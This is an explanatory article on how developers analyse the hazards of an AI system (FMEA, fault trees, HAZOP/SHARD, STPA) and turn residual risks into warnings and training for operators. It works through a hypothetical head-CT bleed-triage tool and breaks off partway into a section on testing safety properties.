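# How developers assess an AI system's hazards during design and pass the remaining risks to its operators

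## From a hazard in the design to a warning for the operator

Hazard assessment is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could do harm before it does any. For an AI system, the work starts with the first design and continues after release. It gives the developer a safer design and a record of the remaining risks. The developer then has to explain those risks to the people who use or supervise the system, through instructions, warnings and training. Engineers developed most of the method from the 1960s onwards for missiles, factory machines and medical devices, and AI developers have adopted much of its vocabulary.

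A hypothetical product illustrates that vocabulary. A company sells hospitals a tool that examines CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) as they come off the scanner. When its model finds signs of bleeding inside the skull, the tool flags the scan and moves it up the reading queue of the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images. The radiologist still reads every scan, and the tool only changes the order. But when a false alarm moves a scan up the queue, the scans behind it wait longer, including any that show bleeding the model missed.

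### Hazard, harm and risk

*Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard ISO 14971 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. ISO confirmed this edition as current in March 2025.

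The US military has defined hazards more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gives the example of fuel, which is not a hazard in itself but becomes one in the wrong place. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes a similar definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety engineering, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. This definition suits software because designers have some control over the states their system gets into, but cannot choose which patients arrive or how busy the night is.

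For the head-CT tool, the hazard is an unflagged scan that shows a bleed and is queued behind flagged scans. It becomes a hazardous situation when a patient with a growing bleed is waiting for that scan's result. The harm is brain damage or death that earlier treatment would have prevented. The model's mistake is an earlier cause. Analysts often struggle with this distinction because a missing flag injures nobody by itself. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide for medical device makers, describes wrong information as one link in a chain of causes and reports that many companies use "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation.

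Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability splits into two factors:

P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, given the hazardous situation)

Suppose a hospital does 10,000 head scans a year, 500 of which show a bleed, and the model misses 5% of the bleeds. That makes 25 missed bleeds a year, each of them a hazardous situation. If the delay does serious harm in one case out of 25, the hospital can expect one injured patient a year, or one per 10,000 scans. A better model reduces the number of missed bleeds, and anything that gets the missed scans read sooner reduces the chance that a miss causes serious harm.

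The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), edition E of the military standard MIL-STD-882, rates severity separately from probability, using a grid of four severity categories and six probability levels. It counts anything that could kill as "catastrophic", which would include a delayed bleed. A catastrophic hazard carries at least a "medium" risk, however rare the accident, unless designers remove the hazard.

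Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken. The draft revision of the main machinery standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added measures too. A hospital, for instance, might require someone to read every head scan within the hour. Residual risk also includes risks nobody thought of, which are not recorded in any file. ISO requires medical-device manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. A draft European standard for AI, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), takes the same approach. A developer that calls the residual risk acceptable is therefore applying a threshold it chose itself.

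### Safety properties and their conditions

Designers can work with a hazard once they have turned it into a safety constraint, a requirement that keeps the system out of the hazardous state. For the head-CT tool the constraint might be that no scan with a bleed goes unflagged. No developer can expect a learned model to meet that every time. What the developer can test is a weaker and longer statement, a safety property: *version 3.2 flags at least 90% of bleeds, with 95% confidence, on scans without contrast dye, of adults, from the two scanner models in the test.*

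Every clause in that sentence specifies a condition that could affect the result. A different scanner produces images with different noise, which takes the tool out of its operating domain, the range of conditions in which the developer designed and tested it. A hospital with older patients sees a different mix of bleeds. A new version counts as a new model for testing purposes. CEN-CENELEC similarly define an AI system's performance as something developers are to evaluate in the system's context of use. ISO's account of a medical device's intended use also includes the patient population, the kind of user and the environment.

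Confidence depends on how many cases the developer tested. If a test set holds 200 bleeds and the tool flags 190, the measured rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%, so the property holds. Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, but a bleed about two weeks old can be almost as grey as the brain beside it, and a model trained on few of these may miss them. If the test set contains 20 such bleeds and the tool flags 19, the rate is again 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the result doesn't show that the property holds for these bleeds.

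Dobbe would object that even a well-supported property of this sort describes only a component. High reliability, in Leveson's phrase, is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because safety is a property of the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions. The objection applies to the head-CT tool. A missed flag may cause a delay of a few minutes when three radiologists are on duty and the queue is short, but a delay of hours when one doctor covers several hospitals at night, even though the model is the same. A developer cannot test every rota, but it can state the staffing that its safety claim assumes and pass that assumption on to the operator.

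### The order of risk reduction

Engineers rank the possible responses to a hazard by how reliable they expect each to be. The ranking comes from American missile programmes. A 1962 US Air Force specification for ballistic missiles put safer design first, followed by safety devices, warning devices and special procedures. The Department of Defense issued the first edition of its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. The 1977 edition has the same four steps but adds training to the last, and the 2012 edition divides the design step into two. The standard also covers hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a page on a reference site for US defence purchasing.

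ISO's machinery standard, ISO 12100, has three steps: inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use. ISO 14971 has much the same three for medical devices. The European draft for AI contains a "hierarchy of risk control", and the EU's AI Act has its own version for high-risk systems. Apart from the number of steps, the main difference is that the military order ranks warning devices separately, while ISO 12100 groups them with information for use.

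| Military order (2012) | ISO machinery steps | What it could mean for the head-CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choice of design | Inherently safe design | Leave the ordinary queue alone and send flagged scans to a second radiologist, so that no flag delays another patient |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Inherently safe design | Retrain the model with more of the bleeds it misses |
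| Add engineered features or devices | Safeguarding | A timer that moves any scan to the top after 45 minutes unread |
| Provide warning devices | Information for use | An on-screen notice when a scan is too blurred to analyse |
| Add signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Information for use | A paragraph in the manual, and a training session, on two-week-old bleeds |

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition of the machinery standard, explains the ranking most plainly. Measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, but safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and "information for use may not be followed". AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* identifies human error and staff turnover as the weaknesses of procedures and training.

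A warning reduces risk only if someone receives it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the warning works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The 45-minute timer depends on none of these steps, so it runs even at three in the morning, and even for a locum who has never opened the manual.

The Department of Defense does not allow a project to record a hazard as eliminated because of training, warnings or protective equipment, however extensive. It also says projects should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone where an accident could kill or permanently disable someone.

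Neither rule forbids a developer from falling back on warnings. The military order of precedence applies within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and a second radiologist is expensive. The ranking also rests on engineering experience. ISO appeals to what "experience has shown" and gives no figures in that passage. Experiments on warnings do provide figures, and these experiments matter more for AI than for a lathe, because an AI developer often knows of a weakness that it cannot yet design out.

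### The chain from analysis to action

The next steps involve three parties. The developer builds the system and releases it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, in this case the hospital. The operator is the person at the screen, here the radiologist. The patient, who bears the risk, doesn't see any of the paperwork. (EU law calls the developer the "provider" and uses "operator" for organisations.)

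The developer has to record each hazard from its analysis in a hazard log and then describe it in the instructions for use. Training based on those instructions has to cover the hazard, and the radiologist has to act on that training. Information about the two-week-old bleed could be lost at any of these steps.

The analysis can miss a hazard entirely. If nobody in the meeting has read many head scans, the team may list "missed bleed" as a single hazard and stop there. Later steps aren't designed to recover what the analysis left out.

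The log is a running record of each hazard, the measures against it and the remaining risk. The Department of Defense requires projects to record details including the initial and target risk, the measures they considered and selected, proof that the risk fell, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Projects must also check that every selected measure works, including written instructions. An entry reading "older bleeds: covered in manual, closed" does not meet that requirement unless someone has checked whether the manual changes how radiologists read scans.

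An engineer's note that the tool misses one in four older bleeds can be reworded in the manual as "performance may vary with patient characteristics", which is true but too vague to be useful to the radiologist. The instructions should also cover the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. The obvious case here is a tired doctor who treats "no flag" as "no bleed", when the developer meant the flag only to set the order of reading.

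Training usually reaches radiologists through the hospital. The company's trainer may meet the ten radiologists on shift that week. If two of them leave and a night service takes over the weekends, half of the people reading the scans a year later may never have heard the warning about older bleeds.

A radiologist who remembers the warning still needs to know what to do about it. A person with enough time can follow the instruction "Read unflagged scans of older patients with a recent fall within the hour", but "Use clinical judgement" gives them nothing new to do.

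Developers also need information from operators after release. Accident reports and user feedback can reveal new hazards or show that a known risk is larger than the developer thought. Under the military standard, someone must then accept the revised risk. Developers may not notice when this information fails to reach them. For example, a radiologist who finds a missed bleed treats the patient and may never tell the company.

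### What learned components change

Much of this method assumes that engineers can write down what each part should do. A reviewer can check the 45-minute timer's code against its specification, but the bleed detector has no specification. Its developer supplied thousands of labelled scans and a numerical objective, and training adjusted the model until it scored well. Nobody wrote a rule for what a bleed looks like in every patient on every scanner, so a reviewer can only check the model against more examples. Dobbe points out that such an objective combines many dangerous scenarios into one number without specifying any of them, and that optimising it makes bad outputs rarer without excluding them. Dobbe advises expecting the model to fail and concentrating scrutiny on the safeguards around it. In the order of risk reduction, this shifts reliance from the model's design to devices like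 the timer.

The errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of case. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that the tool misses one in twenty bleeds of every kind, or that it catches nearly all the common kinds and misses most of a rare one. The hospital with 500 bleeds a year gets 25 misses either way. In the second case, a warning about the rare kind would be very useful, but the developer can write it only if someone has thought to count the misses on those scans separately, because the average doesn't show them.

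Developers also change the model over time. Retraining it to catch more two-week-old bleeds can change its results on fresh ones, so the developer has to test the old safety properties again. The manual, last year's training and the radiologist's feel for the tool are all still based on the previous version. Machinery engineers have begun to face the same problem. ISO's 2025 draft adds a reference to the self-evolving behaviour of AI and a new part on remote software updates. The draft was still open for public comment in September 2026, according to the German standards institute's listing, *Safety of machinery* (DIN, 2026).

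### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study covers every step from finding a hazard in the design to warning the operator. An analysis on paper can show that a team considered older bleeds and chose a measure against them, but not how often the model misses them or that the list of hazards is complete. Tests measure the miss rate, but only for the scans in the test set. A safety case sets out the argument that the tests, the safeguards and the assumptions about use together make the system acceptably safe, and it is only as good as the weakest of those assumptions. Researchers can rank the methods of analysis by giving several teams the same system and comparing what they find, though they can't count the hazards that every team missed unless later incidents reveal them.

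Legal texts establish what a developer has to disclose, but they don't show whether developers comply. Audits of manuals and other published documents give better evidence of what developers do, though a gap in a manual is hard to interpret. If a manual gives no result for older bleeds, the company may never have tested on them, or it may have tested and left the result out. Audits also don't show whether any radiologist opened the document.

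To learn whether a warning works, researchers have to study people. An experiment that gives the warning to a randomly chosen half of a group of radiologists can isolate its effect. The setting is artificial, though, often a short session with more bleeds than a normal shift would bring, and the participants know they are being watched. Observation in working hospitals includes the real queue and the real fatigue, but if reading improves after a training course, the cause might be a new scanner that arrived in the same month. Accident investigators can sometimes trace a single failure from the operator's action back to a line in the hazard log, which no other method does. But their reports can't show how often warnings fail, because they don't investigate the cases where a radiologist remembers the warning and finds the bleed.

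## Analysis on paper: how hazards are found and turned into safety constraints

A team can start looking for hazards before the head-CT tool has a working model, as long as it has a description of the design and a few people who know how a radiology department runs, ideally including someone whose job is reading head scans. Four methods for organising the search come up repeatedly in writing about AI, and they differ mainly in where the team starts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts with the parts of the system and works out what happens when each one fails. In fault tree analysis (FTA), it starts with a bad outcome and works back to the causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it goes through the intended operation step by step and considers how each step could deviate. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the newest of the four, it starts with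 the decisions that control the system and the circumstances in which they would be dangerous.

All scores and percentages for the head-CT tool are hypothetical, like the tool itself.

### FMEA: one part at a time

The team lists the parts of the tool, writes down how each could fail and traces the effect on a patient. It then gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the team expects the failure. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice, and a 10 means that nobody is likely to notice it before it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores and ranks the failures by the result.

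| Part | Failure | Effect on a patient | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from scanner to tool | Scan never arrives | A bleed gets no flag | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Bleed detector | Misses a bleed | A bleed gets no flag | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 |
| Bleed detector | Flags a scan without a bleed | Scans behind it wait a few minutes longer | 4 | 7 | 2 | 56 |
| Queue software | Sends a flagged scan to the bottom | A bleed waits longest of all | 9 | 1 | 4 | 36 |

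The missed bleed scores far higher because it looks exactly like a healthy scan on the screen, whereas a radiologist can recognize a false alarm as soon as they open the images. If the team adds the 45-minute timer, the model still misses as many bleeds, but somebody opens the scan much sooner. The team might then cut the detection score from 9 to 4, which lowers the product to 180. That product is a rough guide at best, since a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4.

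The table has two weaknesses. It gives missed bleeds a single occurrence score, whether they are fresh or two weeks old. Each row also describes one failure while everything else works. In the second row the scan waits its ordinary turn, and in the third some other scans wait a little longer. The table has no row for a patient whose missed bleed waits behind a string of false alarms, which combines the two failures.

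### FTA: combinations of causes

A fault tree shows which combinations of causes can lead to a bad outcome. The team puts the outcome at the top, here a bleed that stays unread for more than an hour, and works out what would be enough to produce it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together.

```
Bleed unread for more than an hour
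└─ OR
   ├─ No radiologist on duty
   └─ AND
      ├─ Scan has no flag
      │  └─ OR
      │     ├─ Model misses the bleed
      │     └─ Scan never reaches the tool
      └─ Unflagged scans wait more than an hour
```

From the tree the team reads off the smallest sufficient combinations, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has three:

- no radiologist on duty
- a missed bleed and a long wait
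- a lost scan and a long wait

The first deserves immediate attention because a single event is enough. The timer adds an event to each of the other two, since it must now fail as well. But if the timer runs on the same server as the detector, one crash stops both the flags and the timer, so a crash plus a long wait is again enough. Engineers draw fault trees partly to find such shared causes.

The team can also put numbers on the tree. Suppose the tool misses 5% of bleeds, and radiologists read 10% of all scans too late. If the two events are independent, the team can multiply:

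0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

So 0.5% of bleeds are not flagged and wait too long to be read. At the hospital with 500 bleeds a year, that is two or three patients.

Now suppose someone goes back through the missed bleeds and finds that radiologists read 40% of those unflagged scans too late. The correct formula uses that conditional rate, P(miss and late) = P(miss) × P(late, given a miss):

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

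The figure is 2%, or ten patients a year. The two events tend to occur together because a scan with a missed bleed waits in the queue behind every flagged scan. The patients whose bleeds the tool misses most often may also have walked in two weeks after a fall, so no emergency doctor is calling for the result.

The tree is the same in both calculations, and an analyst can use the 40% in FTA. But the 10% is easy to get because it is in the hospital's monthly statistics, whereas somebody has to identify the missed bleeds before anyone can calculate the 40%.

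### HAZOP: guide words for a signal

In HAZOP, a method engineers developed in the 1960s, a team takes an intended flow, such as liquid through a pipe, and applies standard guide words like "more", "less" and "reverse" to it. These words fit software poorly, so researchers in the 1990s produced SHARD, a version for computer systems with five guide words of its own: omission, commission, early, late and value. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used SHARD on a medical robot in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Here are the SHARD guide words applied to one signal in the head-CT tool, the flag the detector sends to the queue.

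| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A scan with a bleed gets no flag | The bleed is two weeks old and as grey as the brain | The scan waits its ordinary turn |
| Commission | A scan without a bleed gets a flag | A calcium deposit looks as bright as blood | Other scans wait longer |
| Early | The tool decides before the last images arrive | It starts on an incomplete scan | It misses a bleed in the remaining images |
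| Late | The flag appears 40 minutes after the scan | The server has a backlog | The scan has spent 40 minutes in the ordinary queue |
| Value | The flag lands on another patient's scan | Two records share an identifier | The wrong patient jumps the queue |

The last three rows are new, because neither the FMEA table nor the fault tree included a flag on the wrong patient. For each row, a full analysis would also record how someone would detect the deviation, what protection already exists and what the design team should change. Stefanakos and colleagues caution that the result depends on how imaginatively the analysts apply the words, and on whether the finished system matches the design they analysed.

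A deviation is always a departure from what the designers intended. Suppose the tool correctly flags a small bleed and moves that patient ahead of one with a larger bleed that it missed. The flag arrived on time, on the right scan and with the right value, so none of the five words would point an analyst to the longer wait for the patient with the larger bleed.

### STPA: unsafe control with nothing broken

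The STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The first is to name the losses, meaning anything the system's stakeholders are unwilling to accept. For the head-CT tool, the obvious loss is death or brain damage after a late result, though a hospital could add leaked patient records or wasted radiologist time.

The team then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas want a short list, usually no more than seven to ten, with each hazard describing the whole system. "A scan that shows a bleed stays unread for more than an hour" meets this requirement, but "the model misses a bleed" doesn't because it names a component. The team then inverts the hazard to get the safety constraint that every scan showing a bleed must be read by a radiologist within an hour.

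A second constraint covers the case where the first one fails. If a scan with a bleed has waited an hour, someone must notice and get it read. The handbook recommends leaving the solution open at this stage, but the constraint already narrows the options. Nobody knows which of the unread scans show bleeds, so the hospital has to watch all of them, regardless of the model's output. A team following this reasoning could arrive at the 45-minute timer without discussing the model's accuracy.

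The second step is a diagram of who controls what, with authority running downwards and information running back up. In table form, a simple one for the head-CT tool looks like this:

| Controller | What it decides | What it learns in return |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | New versions, instructions for use | Incident reports, if hospitals send them |
| Radiology manager | Rota, settings, training | Monthly reading times |
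| Radiologist | Which scan to read next, and the result | The list, the flags, the images |
| Tool | Which scans move up the queue | The images |

The diagram can reveal gaps before the analysis continues. The tool reorders the queue without data on how long the other scans have waited or how many radiologists are on duty. The manager sees average reading times but not the times for missed bleeds. An instruction shown as an arrow on the diagram may also not be followed in practice. For example, radiologists may ignore a rule the manager sets about unflagged scans.

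In the third step the team takes each control action and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| Type | Tool moves a scan to the front | Radiologist reads flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Leaves a scan with a bleed in place while flagged scans keep arriving | Passes over a flagged scan that shows a bleed |
| Provided | Moves a scan ahead of an unflagged bleed that has already waited 50 minutes | Opens a flagged scan while an unflagged bleed has already waited 50 minutes |
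| Wrong time or order | Moves up a scan with a bleed 40 minutes after it arrived | Takes flagged scans in order of arrival when the newest shows the largest bleed |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, since moving a scan is a single act | Keeps to flagged scans for three hours while an unflagged bleed waits |

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because moving a scan to the front of the queue is usually desirable. The second row contains a case that the HAZOP guide words missed, in which a correct flag is unsafe because it moves a scan ahead of a more urgent one. The team also has to keep entries that already have a safeguard, since the safeguard might not work when needed. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action belongs somewhere in the table, but a team can still fail to think of one.

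### From a wrong belief to a training requirement

In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. STPA calls these explanations loss scenarios. A controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, which is a set of stored values in software and a mental model in a person. This picture can be wrong even when every component works. *Introduction to STPA*, a set of teaching slides (Thomas, 2020), gives analysts sentences to complete when writing loss scenarios, such as one that says the operator wrongly believes something and continues with "because".

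One scenario might explain why the radiologist reads only flagged scans for three hours. The radiologist is covering the night shift alone and believes that an unflagged scan is probably clear. The list shows a red mark beside flagged scans and nothing beside the rest, so a scan that the tool analysed and didn't flag looks the same as one it couldn't open. For months the tool has caught every fresh bleed the radiologist has seen, and nobody has mentioned that it misses one in four older bleeds.

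Each cause in the scenario calls for a different response. The patient's safety shouldn't depend on what one tired person believes, so the design needs something like the timer. The blank space on the list did nothing to correct that belief, so the display must distinguish scans the tool has analysed and not flagged from scans it has not analysed, and show how long each has waited. The last cause is a gap in knowledge, so before their first shift, all radiologists, including locums and the night service, must read a practice set of unflagged scans that contains two-week-old bleeds and learn how often the tool misses such bleeds.

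A training requirement that comes from a scenario is more specific than "train users on the limitations of the system". It specifies the wrong belief, the people likely to hold it and the situation in which it matters. In Thomas's slides, operator training is one possible output of a scenario, along with design decisions, requirements, procedures, test cases and audits. Each recommendation can be traced to its scenario, so if a later version of the tool catches the older bleeds, the developer can look up which training material is out of date. The slides also turn unsafe actions into operating procedures by stating the opposite, with a time limit. A team could arrive at the one-hour rule for older patients with a recent fall in this way.

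Some scenarios don't lead to a training requirement. Suppose the radiologist suspects a bleed and drags an unflagged scan to the top of the list, but ten seconds later the tool sorts the list again and puts the scan back. The radiologist's judgement and command were both right, but the command had no lasting effect. The developer could write a warning about this, but fixing the software would be better.

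### What analysts found when they applied the methods to AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) keeps the familiar hazard table, with its severity and probability ratings from the US military standard, and adds the operating domain. Each hazard has fields for the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which the hazard arises, any protected characteristic such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors must consider every field, even where they expect no risk. One of the three sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier that misreads cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples of them.

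For the head-CT tool, the "age" field could prompt someone to ask whether older patients have different bleeds, a question the FMEA row for missed bleeds left out. The other two samples, a numerical error that makes a self-driving car accelerate and a data labeller harmed by hateful material, show the range of hazards the table can cover. Khlaaf did not test whether using these fields helps teams find more hazards.

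In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems: a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and used the experience to write PHASE, a step-by-step guideline for people without training in system safety. STPA's four steps carried over with few changes.

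The list of losses had to be widened the most. None of the six losses for the image generators concerned physical safety; they included lost creativity, lost diversity and damage to reputation. The unsafe actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design choices or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. One poor design choice would be for the team preparing the sepsis model's data to include a variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion. The model is meant to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis, but it would then score well in tests partly by repeating what they had already worked out.

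Rismani and colleagues also found that the same alarm can occupy different places in the diagram. It is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it controls the doctor if the hospital requires them to act on it. A developer therefore has to know the hospital's rules to work out what operators need to learn. In one of the paper's loss scenarios, a doctor doesn't understand why the alarm went off and orders the wrong test.

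The evidence for PHASE comes from the authors' own use of it. The lead author did the analyses with advice from the projects' developers and other specialists, and four people tried an early draft of the guideline. The authors acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out some of the ways people work together, and that the result depends on the analysts' values, expertise and available time.

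*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the safety policies of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The analysis identified causes of hazards that the outline had not spelled out. Some were technical, and others were human or organisational, such as commercial pressure to keep a system running after a warning.

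This was a demonstration by one analyst. The outline was not presented as exhaustive, so finding more causes was a fairly easy test, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same ones. In response to the objection that STPA costs too much, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the account of that pilot.

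A language model can help identify hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders, they collected 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard was that the app might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated without the analysis.

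Fifty hazards is still several times the handbook's recommended maximum, and some entries break the handbook's rules. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing solution, and it's hard to see what loss it leads to. Hong and colleagues worked out controls for only three of the 50 hazards. They leave developers to judge which ideas matter, so making hazards easier to generate shifts the effort from thinking of them to sorting them.

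### The mammography robot

The 2026 robot study traces the steps from hazard to requirement further than the others. The robot, MammoBot, has two arms that hold up patients who cannot stay in the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. Stefanakos and colleagues mapped the procedure in eight stages with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives. They applied the SHARD guide words to every stage, then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by people.

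Analysing the radiographer and the patient separately revealed different errors. Radiographers might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, trigger the X-ray before the patient is steady or trust the automation too much. Patients might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to say that something hurts. Many of these actions would be reasonable at another moment. Radiographers could be trained, but a patient who attends screening once every three years will always be unfamiliar with the robot.

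The team refined all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. The first requirement was originally that the robot respond to the radiographer within a second. In the refined version, the robot carries out a command only after it has finished starting up, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. A new display requirement makes the robot indicate when its reading of the patient's posture is provisional. The team chose to build such measures into the system rather than rely on training alone, which follows the order of risk reduction.

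Their tables also record which method prompted each of the 19 refinements. Ten came from the guide words alone, four from STPA alone and five from both. The four from STPA concern the patient's wellbeing, the softening of the robot's grip, feedback and reassurance. These counts can't show which method is better, because the team used them for different purposes and excluded technical faults from the STPA, but they suggest that a developer who used only one would have missed some useful requirements. The analysis covers a modelled procedure, and its severity ratings are based on judgement. Nobody has yet shown that the refined robot is safer with real patients.

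### Whether something has to fail

Leveson and Thomas argue that the three older methods are flawed because each divides the system into parts or events, analyses them separately and combines the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as together, affect each other only in direct and known ways, and have no feedback loops. Those assumptions roughly held for electromechanical machines, but they don't hold for systems that include software and people.

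One of their examples is the crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. The software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, until switches registered weight on the wheels, so that pilots could not deploy the reversers in the air. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still blocked, the power pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The switches, the software and the engines all worked as their designers had specified.

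The head-CT tool can harm a patient in the same way. Its 5% miss rate and number of false alarms may both be within the specification, and the rota may follow hospital policy, yet the patient still waits three hours. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an AI system with several layers of control can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

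Defenders of the older methods reasonably reply that a team can write "misses a bleed" in an FMEA table whether or not the miss counts as a failure under the specification. A fault tree can include human decisions, weather and long queues, and the Moscow accident fits easily into one once someone knows about it. HAZOP requires only a deviation, not a failure, and in the mammography study its guide words revealed many of the timing problems that critics say component methods overlook.

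So the disagreement is mostly about what a method prompts people to think of beforehand, and here the Moscow accident supports STPA. A team going through the parts would ask what happens if a weight switch breaks, but might never ask what happens if it works and the landing is gentle. In STPA, "reversers not provided after touchdown" is one of the first boxes to fill in. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they developed the method and refer readers to presentations at its own workshops, so the claim needs support from people with less at stake.

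The developer of a product like the head-CT tool can use both FMEA and STPA. FMEA works well for the network link and the server, which fail in familiar ways. Khlaaf considers both FMEA and FTA unsuitable for assessing AI itself, but still accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader assessment. STPA is most useful for analysing the queue, the flags and the radiologist's beliefs.

### Whether a model's errors have a probability

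STPA doesn't produce probabilities. It is designed to find the worst case, and teams aren't meant to drop a scenario because it seems unlikely. But a developer with 40 scenarios has to decide which to fix first, and risk depends partly on probability, so someone will eventually want an estimate of how often the model misses a bleed.

Khlaaf doubts that anyone can supply a probability of failure in the way engineers do for hardware. Hardware components wear out or are disrupted by radiation, and after enough of them have failed, the manufacturer knows the average time between failures. Software fails systematically, which means that under the same input and conditions it goes wrong in the same way until someone changes it. A learned model adds a further difficulty because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf calls finding the probability of its failures an open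 problem, although the proposed hazard table has a column for a risk rating that depends on that probability. Leveson and Thomas similarly object that the calculations in a fault tree require random failures, and software and people don't fail at random.

The objection is right about the model, since a detector with fixed settings may give the same answer every time for the same scan, but it is less convincing about the patients, because which patients are scanned varies. If the developer tests the tool on a representative sample of scans, the 5% is a real frequency, the share of bleeds in that population that the tool misses. It depends on both the model and the population, so it holds only within the operating domain.

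This defence depends on having a population to sample. The head-CT tool has one because its intended purpose limits it to certain patients and scanners. A general-purpose model has none because anyone can use it for anything, and Khlaaf argues that assessing its risk for every possible task is intractable. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. Barrett and colleagues report a similar split in research on losing control of AI systems, where some authors reject the classic probabilistic methods for complex systems and others look for new versions of them.

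Multiplying accurate rates can still give the wrong answer if the events are related. In the fault tree, the 5% and the 10% could both be accurate and the answer of 0.5% would still be only a quarter of the true rate. A team that hasn't measured how often the two events occur together can at least state an upper limit. The share of bleeds that the tool misses and radiologists read too late can't exceed 5%, and it reaches 5% only if every missed bleed waits too long. For the hospital with 500 bleeds a year, that limit is 25 patients a year, while multiplying the rates gives two or three. The gap gives the developer a good reason to look at the missed scans.

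## Tests and safety arguments: what it takes to show that a safety property holds

A finished hazard analysis gives the developer of the head-CT tool a list of safety constraints, such as the rule that a radiologist must read a scan within an hour if it shows a bleed. Testing could disprove this rule by finding one late reading, but it can't confirm the rule, because the next reading could be late even after a thousand on time. Before testing, the developer has to decide what counts as a failure, how many failures to tolerate and how confident it wants to be in the result.

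### From a constraint to a claim with numbers

The threshold is the tolerable failure rate, and the confidence level limits the chance that a tool exceeding that rate will pass by luck. At 95% confidence, that chance is at most one in 20.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle that learns to drive by trial and error. The vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must not spend more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, a limit that came from a HAZOP. It must also not hit an obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, although the literal wording only requires the vehicle to avoid collisions one time in ten.

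The 60% requirement has no confidence level. Even if 60 of 100 trial missions succeed, the vehicle's true success rate could be little more than 50%.

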